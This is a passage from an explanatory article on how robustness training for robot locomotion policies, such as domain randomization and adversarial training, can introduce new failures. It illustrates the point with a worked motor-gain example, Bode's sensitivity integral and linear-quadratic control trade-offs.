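# When robustness training gives robot policies new ways to fail

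## What is robustness training, and when has it caused a failure?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is now a common way to teach legged robots to walk. Most of the practice takes place in a physics simulator, because learning to walk takes millions of attempts and many falls. No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so engineers deliberately disturb the simulated robot by changing the friction of the floor, corrupting the sensor readings, and shoving the body sideways. Robustness training is any change to training meant to keep a robot working under a stated set of such disturbances. It often works, but it can also leave a robot unable to do something it could have done after ordinary training, which uses only the undisturbed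 task.

### A robot that learns to walk in simulation

The TRON 1, a two-legged robot of about 19 kg that balances on points instead of feet, is a convenient example because *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly everything that went into its training. The *state* is the whole physical situation at one instant, including where each part of the robot is, how fast it moves, what forces act on the feet and how slippery the ground is. The robot cannot measure all of that, so it works from an *observation*, which for the TRON 1 consists of the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of six joints, the velocity the operator has asked for, the previous action and some timing signals for the gait. The observation leaves out forward speed and foot forces, which the simulator can supply during training but the robot's sensors cannot.

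The *action* is a set of six numbers. In legged robots generally, an action is usually a target position for each joint, which a motor controller converts into torque, and new targets arrive about 50 to 200 times a second (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*). The *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions.

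At every step the simulator computes a *reward*. Dai and colleagues give the TRON 1 up to 1.5 points for moving at the commanded speed and up to 0.75 for turning at the commanded rate, and they subtract points for tilting, jerky commands, motor effort and carrying the body above or below 0.65 m. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting a little less. The learning algorithm runs the current policy many times, finds which actions led to better returns than expected, and makes the policy more likely to choose them. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) ran 4,096 simulations of a four-legged robot in parallel for this purpose.

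Engineers then copy the finished policy onto the robot, which may well fall over. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) defines the sim-to-real gap as the unreliable transfer of good simulated performance to the real robot, and notes that hand-designed controllers have this problem too. According to *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a controller performs as well on the robot as in simulation only if the simulator models the robot and its motors accurately.

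Without randomization in training, a policy that works in simulation can fail completely on the real robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained with no randomization and no noise. In a simulation that also had neither, it survived about as often as the randomized policies did in theirs (0.95 against 0.91 and 0.94 in one set of runs). On the physical bicycle, such policies caused strong vibrations and the bicycle fell immediately. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports a similar contrast for a physical robot hand that had to turn an object to one target orientation after another. Policies trained with every randomization reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with 0 for policies trained with none. Training with every randomization took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 years without any.

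### Good on average, or good at worst

Ordinary training fixes one set of conditions, the nominal ones, and looks for the policy with the highest return there. Write $\phi$ for a full description of the conditions (mass, friction, sensor error, delay and so on), $\phi_0$ for the nominal conditions and $\pi$ for the policy. The expected return of $\pi$ under $\phi$ is

$$J(\pi,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

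Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events in the policy and the physics. The conditions $\phi$ determine what the sensors read and how one state leads to the next. Ordinary training maximizes $J(\pi,\phi_0)$.

Robustness training puts a whole disturbance set $\Phi$ in place of the single $\phi_0$. One option is to maximize the average return over that set:

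$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\phi)\right]$$

where $p$ is the probability distribution from which the simulator draws its conditions. Domain randomization works this way. The simulator draws a new mass or friction at the start of each attempt and training otherwise proceeds as usual. The other option is to maximize the return under the worst condition in the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\phi\in\Phi}\ J(\pi,\phi)$$

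This formula selects the policy whose lowest return across the conditions in $\Phi$ is highest. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) give this as the classical form in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust learning algorithms. In that form, the minimum is taken over the possible dynamics, which are the rules that determine the next state from a state and an action. Finding the exact minimum is rarely practical with a neural network, so adversarial training approximates it, often with a second network that earns reward whenever the first one loses it.

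The average and worst-case objectives can favour different policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brisk gait scores 10 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, while a crouched shuffle scores 6 on the dry floor and 5 on the wet. If the simulator draws a dry floor nine times in ten, the brisk gait has the higher average, 9.0 against 5.9, but the shuffle has the better worst case, 5 against 0. If the floor is wet half the time, the shuffle also has the higher average, 5.5 against 5.0.

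Neither formula includes a term for how well the ordinarily trained policy could perform. The average counts nominal conditions only in proportion to how often they are drawn. The worst-case objective guarantees only a minimum return in nominal conditions, and only if $\Phi$ includes them. In that case, a policy that earns at least 5 everywhere in $\Phi$ also earns at least 5 in nominal conditions. Both objectives therefore permit the return on the dry floor to fall from 10 to 6, and the return alone doesn't show whether a policy that earns 6 still does the job.

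The choice of $\Phi$ matters at least as much as the choice of formula, so calling a policy robust without stating the disturbance set means very little. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects published definitions of robustness, some of which cover only uncertainty about the dynamics, and proposes a broader one that covers all the information the policy receives.

### What the training disturbs

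Researchers usually classify the interventions by where they enter the loop between robot and world. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test tasks, has separate modules that disturb observations, actions and the environment. Chen and colleagues add delays and scene changes, and they group pushes with dynamics. For robots, it helps to separate pushes from the rest of the physics, which gives five kinds of intervention.

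- *Physics.* The simulator varies mass, friction, motor strength and similar properties, usually by domain randomization. Dai and colleagues trained one TRON 1 policy with added masses from −1 to 3 kg and friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2, and a second one with −1 to 20 kg and 0.05 to 1.5.
- *Observations.* The robot's true situation stays as it is, but the policy receives false readings. The mild version adds random noise or a constant offset. In an adversarial version called ATLA, a second network learns to pick damaging errors within a fixed bound, and its updates alternate with those of the policy.
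- *Actions.* The policy chooses one command and the motors carry out another. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, either let an adversary replace the action with some probability $\alpha$ or let it add a perturbation to every action. In their simulated tests the resulting policies also did better with no disturbance at all, so a cost in nominal conditions is not inevitable.
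- *External forces.* The simulator pushes the robot, as in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), where the body of a legged robot received random pushes at intervals during training. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL, a trained adversary chooses the forces within a limit. Chen and colleagues set that limit at 5 newtons on the foot of a simulated hopping robot.
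- *Timing.* Commands or readings arrive late. For a two-legged robot that walks by sight, *No More Blind Spots* (2025) delays torque commands by up to 3 milliseconds and the map of the terrain by up to 100. A late command may be the right response to a situation that has already passed, and for a balancing robot that can mean a fall.

Many training recipes mix several of these, which makes it hard to trace a side effect to any one of them.

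### When the training is to blame

A robustness-trained robot may do badly because it performs somewhat worse everywhere. Frey and colleagues write that domain randomization makes a policy more resilient but less optimal, because the policy learns an average solution that fits no particular robot or place. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a tutorial, warns that such a policy may act conservatively even on the nominal robot, and *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) makes the same point about excessively wide randomization ranges on a humanoid. A conservative policy gives up speed, accuracy or energy efficiency to stay safe, but it still completes the task.

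The failure may also be an old one that robustness training did not fix. The TRON 1 policy with the narrow ranges completed about 3% of its simulated test segments under a load of 15 kg, five times the heaviest load used in its training. Nothing suggests that a policy trained without randomization would have done better. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found that robust methods did not consistently beat standard ones by much in simulated control.

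Robustness training has caused an *introduced failure* when the robustness-trained policy fails in conditions where the ordinarily trained policy reliably succeeds.

| | Robustness-trained policy succeeds | Robustness-trained policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinarily trained policy succeeds** | No failure, though perhaps a uniform loss | Introduced failure |
| **Ordinarily trained policy fails** | Old failure cured | Old failure not cured |

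Watching only a robustness-trained robot shows whether it fails, but not whether an ordinarily trained robot would have failed too. Danesh and colleagues describe what a four-legged robot does when the range of values randomized in training doesn't include the true value. If the simulated loads are too heavy, the robot carries its body too high and tips over. If they are too light, it crouches and risks striking the ground. If the simulated floor has too much grip, it slips and falls. The descriptions include no trial counts and no comparison with an ordinarily trained policy, so it is unclear whether robustness training introduced these failures, as it appears to have. A policy trained on a single wrong friction value would presumably slip too.

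Work on image classifiers already has a measure for this comparison. When a new model replaces an old one, a *negative flip* is an example that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\hat y_i^{\,\mathrm{new}}\neq y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\,\mathrm{old}}=y_i\right)$$

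where $N$ is the number of test examples, $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$, the two $\hat y_i$ are the models' predictions, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Averages hide these flips. If the old model is right on 80 examples out of 100 and the new one on 85, the new one may have fixed 12 and broken 7. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that the problem extends to adversarial robustness, which can improve overall while the new model fails on attacked images that the old one handled.

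This needs amending for robots, because a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture, whereas a robot may fall on one attempt and stay up on the next. Success therefore has to be measured as a rate over repeated attempts, and preferably over several training runs, since the same algorithm can produce different policies from different random starts. The comparison must also use the same task, test conditions, definition of success and amount of practice. Differences in practice are easy to miss. The main benchmark in *RobustRLlib* gives policies trained with ATLA about 5 million steps of practice, following the method's original settings, while ordinary policies built on the same base algorithm get 2 million.

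In the TRON 1 study, the closest result to a failure introduced by robustness training came from a policy that learned to walk in a crouch. Dai and colleagues moved their policies to a second simulator, lowered the floor's friction coefficient to 0.25 and issued a new velocity command every 10 seconds for 1,000 seconds. Over three training runs, the policy trained with narrow ranges completed 54% of the 10-second segments without failure. The policy trained with wide ranges completed none, even though a friction of 0.25 lay inside its training range and outside the other's. The researchers counted its crouch as failure because the task called for upright walking, but the reward penalised crouching only slightly. The height penalty is the square of the deviation in metres, so a drop of 0.3 m loses 0.09 points a step, while keeping to the commanded speed earns up to 1.5.

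This is suggestive but does not meet the definition. The experiment included no ordinarily trained policy, because the narrow policy had also trained with randomization, and 54% is not reliable success. The crouch might also have been scored differently if the robot only had to stay on its feet. The narrow policy failed every trial on a real oiled surface, and the researchers report no hardware trials of the wide policy.

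### Four grades of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from physical robots trained by reinforcement learning, but it is also the scarcest, and the samples are small. Dai and colleagues tested their final policy in five trials per condition, so its 80% success rate under the heavy load means it succeeded in four of five trials.

Researchers can run far more trials in simulation than on hardware, and they can control the disturbance exactly. Chen and colleagues ran five training seeds and 20 episodes for each condition in their main benchmark. The weakness is the sim-to-real gap. The bicycle policy that rode well in simulation fell on the trail, and a failure in simulation may never occur on hardware.

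Video-game agents also learn by reinforcement, typically from images and with a short list of possible moves. Studying them can show how robustness training changes a policy's decisions. But they have no motors to saturate or body to balance, so a result from a game can justify a robot experiment but can't replace it.

Robots trained by supervised learning copy recorded examples of correct output instead of pursuing a reward. Studies of these robots may involve real hardware, unlike studies of games, but the policies have not learned from the consequences of their own actions, and robustness training may distort them in a different way. It is hard to say which of these two kinds of study deserves more weight, and the answer probably depends on whether the failure arises in perception or in movement.

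## Why can protection against one disturbance move errors elsewhere?

The crouching TRON 1 policy had to walk under loads and on floors that call for different gaits. In a robot that complicated, it is hard to see how preparing a policy for one condition makes it worse in another. The example below is invented and involves no learning. A single number describes its whole policy, so we can work out by hand what happens in every condition.

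### One gain for many motors

A robot on a straight track stands 1 m from its target, and a motor has to bring it back. Write $x(t)$ for the offset in metres at step $t$ and $u(t)$ for the command to the motor. The next offset is

$$x(t+1)=x(t)+b\,u(t)$$

where $b$ is the motor strength, meaning the distance that one unit of command moves the robot. The policy is $u(t)=-k\,x(t)$, so it pushes back in proportion to the offset. Control engineers call a policy like this a controller and call $k$ its gain. Putting the two equations together gives

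$$x(t+1)=(1-bk)\,x(t)$$

Each step multiplies the robot's offset from the target by $1-bk$, so after five steps the offset is $(1-bk)^5$ metres. If $1-bk$ is between −1 and 1, the offset shrinks towards zero. If it is below −1, the robot overshoots the target by more each time.

The nominal motor strength is $b=1$. Ordinary training therefore arrives at $k=1$, which removes the whole offset in one step. Now suppose the engineers don't trust the motor and want protection for every $b$ from 0.5 to 4.5. The worst-case objective looks for the gain whose largest $|1-bk|$ over that range is as small as possible. The largest value always occurs at one end of the range. The weakest motor leaves $1-0.5k$ of the offset and the strongest overshoots by $4.5k-1$. Raising $k$ improves the one and worsens the other, so the best $k$ makes them equal:

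$$1-0.5k=4.5k-1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k=\frac{2}{0.5+4.5}=0.4$$

At $b=4.5$, the ordinary controller multiplies the offset by −3.5 at every step, so after five steps the robot is 525 m away on the other side. The worst-case controller brings it to within 0.33 m in the same time and keeps converging. But the worst-case controller is slower at $b=0.5$, where it leaves 33% of the offset after five steps, compared with 3% for the ordinary controller.

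Whether that counts as a failure depends on the task. If success means an offset of at most 0.1 m after five steps, the ordinary controller succeeds for $b$ from about 0.37 to 1.63, and the worst-case controller from about 0.92 to 4.08. The worst-case controller's disturbance set includes a motor weakened to half strength, perhaps by a low battery. Yet that controller fails at half strength and the ordinary one succeeds, so this is an introduced failure. The worst-case controller would also succeed if it had eleven steps, but a robot that is tipping over may not have time for the extra six.

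A policy trained by domain randomization can fail even when the randomized range covers the true physics. Here $b=0.5$ is within the range, but the controller still misses the deadline. Danesh and colleagues write that a policy with such coverage will be able to perform in the deployment domain, which is too strong as a general rule.

Most engineers would still choose the worst-case controller. If every $b$ between 0.5 and 4.5 is equally likely, the worst-case controller succeeds 79% of the time and the ordinary controller succeeds 28% of the time. But when $b$ is below 0.92, which happens in 11% of draws, the ordinary controller succeeds and the worst-case controller fails. These cases are the negative flips described in the previous section.

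No value of $k$ succeeds at both ends of the range, because $b=0.5$ needs a gain of at least 0.74 and $b=4.5$ needs a gain of at most 0.36. In this problem, one gain can cover a range only if the strongest motor is at most about 4.4 times as strong as the weakest, and here the ratio is 9. The failures therefore come from the width of the disturbance set. If the range were only 0.5 to 1.5, the worst-case gain would be $2/(0.5+1.5)=1$, the same as the ordinary gain. Once the upper limit passes about 2.2, the worst-case controller starts to fail at 0.5, even though the half-strength motor itself has not changed. In the simplest form of error relocation, error falls for strong motors and rises for weak ones.

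### Averaging leads to a similar compromise

One might hope that domain randomization, with its average objective, avoids this. It doesn't. Take the squared error after one step and average it over the same range of motors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-bk)^2\right]=1-2k\,\mathbb{E}[b]+k^2\,\mathbb{E}[b^2]$$

The minimum is at

$$k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}=\frac{2.5}{7.58}\approx 0.33$$

This gain is lower than the worst-case one because the average weights each motor's ideal gain by $b^2$. For a motor of strength $b$, the ideal gain is $1/b$, and $(1-bk)^2$ equals $b^2(1/b-k)^2$. A motor of strength 4.5 therefore counts 81 times as much as one of strength 0.5.

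| Controller | Gain $k$ | Offset left at $b=0.5$ | Offset left at $b=1$ | Offset left at $b=4.5$ | Succeeds for $b$ between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3% | 0% | grows 525-fold | 0.37 and 1.63 |
| Worst-case | 0.4 | 33% | 8% | 33% | 0.92 and 4.08 |
| Averaging | 0.33 | 41% | 14% | 3% | 1.12 and 4.95 |

The averaging controller succeeds for 85% of the motors in the range, more than either of the others. But it fails at $b=1$, the nominal strength, where the ordinary controller needs only one step. Its exact gain depends on the quantity averaged. Averaging the squared offset after five steps gives a gain of about 0.37, and averaging the long-run squared offset under continual random noise gives about 0.35. Both gains fail at $b=0.5$.

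The long-run version is a one-dimensional case of the problem in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026), which looks for one linear controller with the lowest average cost across a set of sampled systems. The paper has to assume that at least one controller stabilizes all of them. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average cost is infinite if the controller leaves any group of systems with non-zero probability unstable. In the motor example, this rules out every gain of 0.44 or more, however rare the strongest motors are. Minimizing the average over an unlimited future therefore imposes a worst-case requirement that no motor in the range diverges. This requirement should have less influence in robot training, where attempts end after a fixed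 time and one bad attempt can lose only a limited amount of reward.

### Why the policy can't pick the right gain

Every motor strength has a perfect gain, so the only problem is that the robot doesn't know which one to use. At 1 m from the target, it observes 1 m whatever the motor strength, but the right command is −2 for the weakest motor and about −0.22 for the strongest. A policy without memory has only this observation to use, so it must issue the same command in both cases.

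The learning algorithm has the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a second network often estimates the value of an action, meaning the return that should follow it. Danesh and colleagues describe what this estimate becomes under domain randomization. If the network is not told the physical parameters $\phi$, it converges roughly to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a;\phi)\right]$$

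where $Q^{\pi}(s,a;\phi)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ under the parameters $\phi$. The policy then learns to choose the action with the highest average value, which may not be the best action under any particular $\phi$. More training would not help, and neither would a larger network, because the observation lacks the information that the decision needs.

### A network that is too small

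The compromise can persist in a weaker form even when the policy receives the motor strength $b$ as an input. The ideal gain, $1/b$, is a curve, but suppose the policy can represent only a straight line. Minimizing the same average one-step error then gives roughly $k=0.84-0.15b$. This policy succeeds across the whole range from 0.5 to 4.5, so the extra input helps a great deal. Yet at $b=0.5$ it leaves 9% of the offset, three times as much as the ordinary controller, because a line that fit weak motors better would fit strong ones worse.

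A neural network can represent far more than a straight line, but it has a limited number of weights and limited training to set them. If the disturbance set requires many different responses, the network may approximate some of them badly. It will tend to do so where errors reduce average reward only slightly or where the simulator rarely samples the condition. The nominal conditions can easily be among these because they are a single point in a wide range.

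It is hard to say how often this happens in real robot policies. The linear controllers in the theoretical work have no network to enlarge, and lower returns under wider randomization could come from either a small network or missing information. An experiment could distinguish these causes by enlarging the network while keeping the observations and the disturbance set fixed, which should reduce failures caused by lack of capacity but not those caused by missing information.

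### The policy changes what it learns from

Someone who computes $k$ from a formula can consider every motor strength and offset equally, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning learns only from the states it visits. If it starts to crouch because of heavy loads, it will collect a lot of experience of crouched walking and little of upright walking. It may never discover that upright walking earns more reward without the load, even if its observations and network would allow it to use both gaits.

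Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie improve their controller in rounds, each combining the improvements calculated for the individual systems. Even when the calculation is exact, a system's weight in that combination depends on how widely its state varies under the current controller. In the motor example with $k=0.4$ and steady random noise, the mean squared offset is 2.8 times as large at $b=0.5$ or $b=4.5$ as at $b=2.5$. Conditions that the current controller handles poorly therefore have more influence on the next one. In a robot simulator, the hardest conditions may instead have less influence, because an attempt usually ends when the robot falls, and those conditions can then supply the fewest steps of experience.

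*Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (Xiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence from robot learning. The researchers trained policies for a four-legged robot in simulation and found that the wider the randomized ranges, the lower the return after training converged. They also describe a lower body height in use. They attribute this to the robot's inability to observe all the physical parameters and to randomization greatly enlarging the space that the policy has to explore during training.

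The researchers' own remedy helps separate these causes, though they did not design it as a test. They first trained a policy without randomization, along with a network that predicts the next observation in the undisturbed simulator. They then trained a robust policy that received the undisturbed policy's action and the predicted observation as extra inputs. Both inputs are computed from observations the robot already had, so they add no information about the hidden physics. Over 1,000 simulated trials, the error in following the commanded forward and sideways speed still fell from 0.387 to 0.162 on rough slopes and from 2.371 to 0.992 on stairs, although the turning error on stairs rose slightly, from 0.515 to 0.552. If missing information fully explained the loss, the extra inputs should not have helped this much. At least part of the loss probably came from the difficulty of finding a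 good policy, but the extra networks also added capacity, so the result can't isolate the effect of the states visited.

### The waterbed effect

Feedback control also has a limit that would remain even with full knowledge of the motor and an unlimited network. This limit concerns the frequency of a disturbance, or how quickly it changes.

For a linear feedback loop, engineers define the sensitivity function $S(j\omega)=1/(1+L(j\omega))$. Here $\omega$ is the frequency and $L$ is the loop transfer function, which describes how the controller and the robot together respond to a signal at each frequency. The size of $S$ is the factor by which feedback scales a disturbance. A value of 0.5 means that feedback halves the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Bode's sensitivity integral, which the engineer Hendrik Bode discovered, adds up the logarithm of this factor over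 all frequencies:

$$\int_0^{\infty}\ln\left|S(j\omega)\right|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_{k}\mathrm{Re}(p_k)$$

The $p_k$ are the unstable poles of $L$. Each corresponds to a motion that grows without feedback, at a rate equal to the pole's real part, $\mathrm{Re}(p_k)$. This form of the equation assumes that the loop is linear, has properties that don't change over time, has one input and one output, and is stable with feedback. It also assumes that $L$ has at least two more poles than zeros, so its response drops off quickly enough at high frequencies.

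If nothing in the loop is unstable by itself, the right-hand side is zero, so feedback that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. For example, halving every disturbance across a band 10 radians per second wide could mean amplifying disturbances by a factor of 1.41 across a band twice as wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. In principle the amplification could be spread thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, but real motors and sensors respond only up to a certain frequency, so it has to fit into a limited band.

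The tradeoff is worse for a balancing robot. An upright pendulum 1 m long falls at a rate of about 3.1 per second, which makes the right-hand side about 9.8, so total amplification must exceed total reduction.

The motor example obeys the corresponding law for systems that move in discrete steps, again with a total of zero. Suppose the motor has its nominal strength and the target moves. If the target drifts away at 1 cm per step, the ordinary controller with $k=1$ trails it by 1 cm and the worst-case controller with $k=0.4$ trails it by 2.5 cm. If the target jumps back and forth between +1 cm and −1 cm each step, the ordinary controller always goes to where the target has just been and ends up 2 cm off. The worst-case controller reacts less and is off by 1.25 cm. Lowering the gain to cope with strong motors has, as a side effect, improved the response to fast disturbances and worsened the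 response to slow ones.

Bode's integral is a theorem about linear feedback loops with fixed properties. A neural-network policy is usually nonlinear and subject to abrupt changes, such as a foot striking the ground, so for most learned policies the waterbed effect is only an analogy. It is closer to literally true when the disturbances are small and the robot stays near one steady posture, because a linear approximation of the policy may then be good. The integral applies to both ordinary and robust controllers. It shows that a loop tuned to resist fast disturbances may have to resist slow ones less well, but it doesn't show that robustness training caused any particular failure.

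### How much robustness costs in linear systems

Linear-quadratic control extends the motor example to states with many components. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, and the cost function is quadratic in both. Researchers can calculate the best controller exactly, so they can measure how much robustness reduces performance without random variation between training runs affecting the result.

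Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, consider the system

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t+\delta_t$$

in which $w_t$ is random noise and an adversary chooses $\delta_t$. The controller has the form $u_t=Kx_t$, with a matrix $K$ of gains, and pays $x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t$ at each step. The adversary tries to make this cost as high as possible but has to pay $\gamma^2\|\delta_t\|^2$ for its interference. When $\gamma$ is very large, interference is too expensive to matter and the best controller is the ordinary one, $K_\star$. Lowering $\gamma$ gives a more robust controller, $K_\gamma$.

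The trade-off then shows when the adversary is switched off. Write $\mathrm{NC}$ for the nominal cost, the long-run average cost with random noise only. The extra nominal cost of the robust controller is

$$\mathrm{NC}(K_\gamma)-\mathrm{NC}(K_\star)=\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma(K_\gamma)(K_\gamma-K_\star)^{\top}(R+B^{\top}P_\star B)(K_\gamma-K_\star)\right)$$

where $\Sigma(K_\gamma)$ measures how widely the state varies under the robust controller and $P_\star$ gives the cost of starting from each state under the ordinary one. The difference between the two controllers enters squared, so a little robustness costs very little. The motor example behaves the same way if noise is constant and effort is free. Lowering the gain from 1 to 0.9 raises the nominal mean squared offset by 1%, and lowering it to 0.4 raises it by 56%.

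Lee and colleagues then bound the extra cost from above and below. For large enough $\gamma$, and leaving out other properties of the system, the upper bound is proportional to $\sigma_w^2\gamma^{-4}/\nu$ and the lower bound to $\sigma_w^2\gamma^{-4}\eta^2$. Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance, $\nu$ measures how easily commands can move the state in the direction that is hardest to control, and $\eta$ measures how strongly disturbances build up under the ordinary controller. The trade-off is therefore small when the motors can steer the system well in every direction, and large when disturbances build up strongly. It is presumably large for a robot that balances on point feet and has to take a step to correct its lean, but the theorem does not cover walking.

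The simulations agree with the bounds. In a system where commands affect position only through velocity, the gap between the two controllers shrank steadily as the link between velocity and position grew stronger. In a linear model of a Boeing 747, the ordinary controller did best under plain random noise, and the robust one came close. When the average disturbance drifted slowly up and down, the robust controller did best of the four compared.

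A later paper, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), shows that the trade-off also worsens when measurements reveal little about the state. In its simulations, the effects of poor steering and poor sensing compounded each other. In one test, a cart balances a pole while a camera tracks a single point on the pole. In the linear model of this task, the trade-off was more severe the lower the point was on the pole.

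When Lee and colleagues simulated the full pole instead of its linear approximation, however, the robust controller clearly outperformed the ordinary one at all three camera points they tried, with only slight random noise as a disturbance. The ordinary controller was optimal for the linear model, which the simulated pole did not quite follow. Any claim that robustness reduces nominal performance therefore assumes that the designer has described the conditions correctly. If the description is slightly wrong, the robust controller may perform better even without a larger disturbance.

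The bounds apply to an adversary that is penalized for its interference, and the researchers only conjecture that the same pattern holds for one with a fixed budget. They cover added forces but not an unknown motor strength, and they measure cost rather than task success.

Fujinami and colleagues come closer to the motor example, because in their problem the engineer doesn't know the system and has to estimate it from $N$ experiments. They compare three designs, which treat the estimate as correct, minimize the average cost over a range around it, or guard against the worst case in that range. Their upper bound on the excess cost of the averaging design contains the term

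$$2\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(V(\mathcal{D})\,H(\theta^\star)\right)$$

where $V(\mathcal{D})$ is the variance of the randomized parameters and $H(\theta^\star)$ measures how much the cost rises when the controller suits the wrong parameters. A wider range thus means a weaker guarantee for the true system. The term need not stay large, though. If the engineer randomizes only over the values that the data still leave plausible, the range narrows as experiments accumulate, and the excess cost falls as fast as any method can achieve, apart from a constant factor.

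The same work shows that a controller designed without accounting for uncertainty can fail to stabilize a system. In one example, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step without control, but the engineer estimates 1.01. A controller designed for that estimate still lets the state grow by a factor of about 1.008 per step. A worst-case design stabilizes the system if its range lies between 0.3 and 1.8 and includes the true value. In simulations of a linear system with three state variables and 500 random seeds, both the averaging and the worst-case designs achieved stability with fewer experiments than the design that treated the estimate as exact.

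Fujinami and colleagues could not prove this advantage for averaging because they could not rule out that a controller trained on a very wide range has a very high cost near the true system while doing well elsewhere. They did not observe this relocation of error, but the motor example shows that a milder version is easy to produce.

### When there is no trade-off

Sometimes one policy is best in every condition. Suppose the robot on the track has a known motor strength of 1, and the disturbance is a push that moves it by $\delta(t)$ at each step. With $k=1$ the next offset is exactly $\delta(t)$. Any other gain adds a remnant of the old offset to the new push. So if effort isn't penalized, the same controller is best with or without pushes, and training against them would leave it unchanged. This is consistent with the lower bound in the 2022 paper. The bound contains the factor $\sigma_{\min}(A+BK_\star)^2$,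 which is zero here because the ordinary controller leaves nothing of the old offset. When a robot has fewer motors than directions in which it can move, the ordinary controller usually does leave some of it.

The requirement is weaker if the controller only has to succeed, not achieve the best possible return. A gain of 0.74 meets the 0.1 m target for every motor strength from 0.5 to 2.2. At $b=1$ it is slower than the ordinary controller but still succeeds.

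The compromise also disappears if the policy can infer the condition from its observations. A voltage sensor might show that the battery is low. Even without one, a policy that remembers its first command and how far the robot then moved can infer the motor strength. This works only if the information arrives before the policy needs it. A legged robot detects how slippery a floor is by stepping on it, so it must take the first step without that information.

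## What happened when robots were trained on adversarial inputs?

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, 2021) tested three camera networks and four laser-scanner networks on a wheeled robot. The networks with the strictest robustness training performed worst. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, 2022; published in a robotics journal in March 2023) tested 456 networks to see whether newer methods would change that result.

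All of these networks learned by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but the results are still relevant to learned robot policies. As with a policy from reinforcement learning, the network turns each sensor reading into a command, which affects the next reading. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a policy that imitates demonstrations with low error can still fail on the robot, because its own mistakes can take it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. A small change in accuracy on recorded data might therefore matter a great deal on the robot, or hardly at all. Supervised learning may also make the harm look worse than it would be under reinforcement learning, where a policy that drifts off course during training can learn to recover.

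### From altered images to forbidden commands

A network $f_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$. For each of $n$ training examples it receives an input $x_i$, such as a camera image, and should return the correct output $y_i$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the actual output is. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\left(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\right)$$

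Adversarial training replaces each input with the most damaging version of it within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\left(y_i,f_\theta(\tilde{x})\right)$$

The disturbance set here is a small neighbourhood around each training image. Lechner and colleagues measure its size, $\varepsilon$, in steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. A change of two steps per pixel is too small for a person to notice.

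Training has to find a damaging image at every step, so the search must be fast. The fast gradient sign method makes a single move:

$$\tilde{x}=x_i+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. It can miss images that raise the loss further, so a network that withstands it may still fail under a stronger attack.

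A robot also needs protection in situations unlike any training example. Nobody wants to collect many recordings of a robot about to hit a person. For this purpose Lechner and colleagues propose *safety-domain training*, in which the designer specifies $k$ regions of input, $D_1$ to $D_k$, and a required output $z_j$ for each region $D_j$. The worst loss anywhere in that region is

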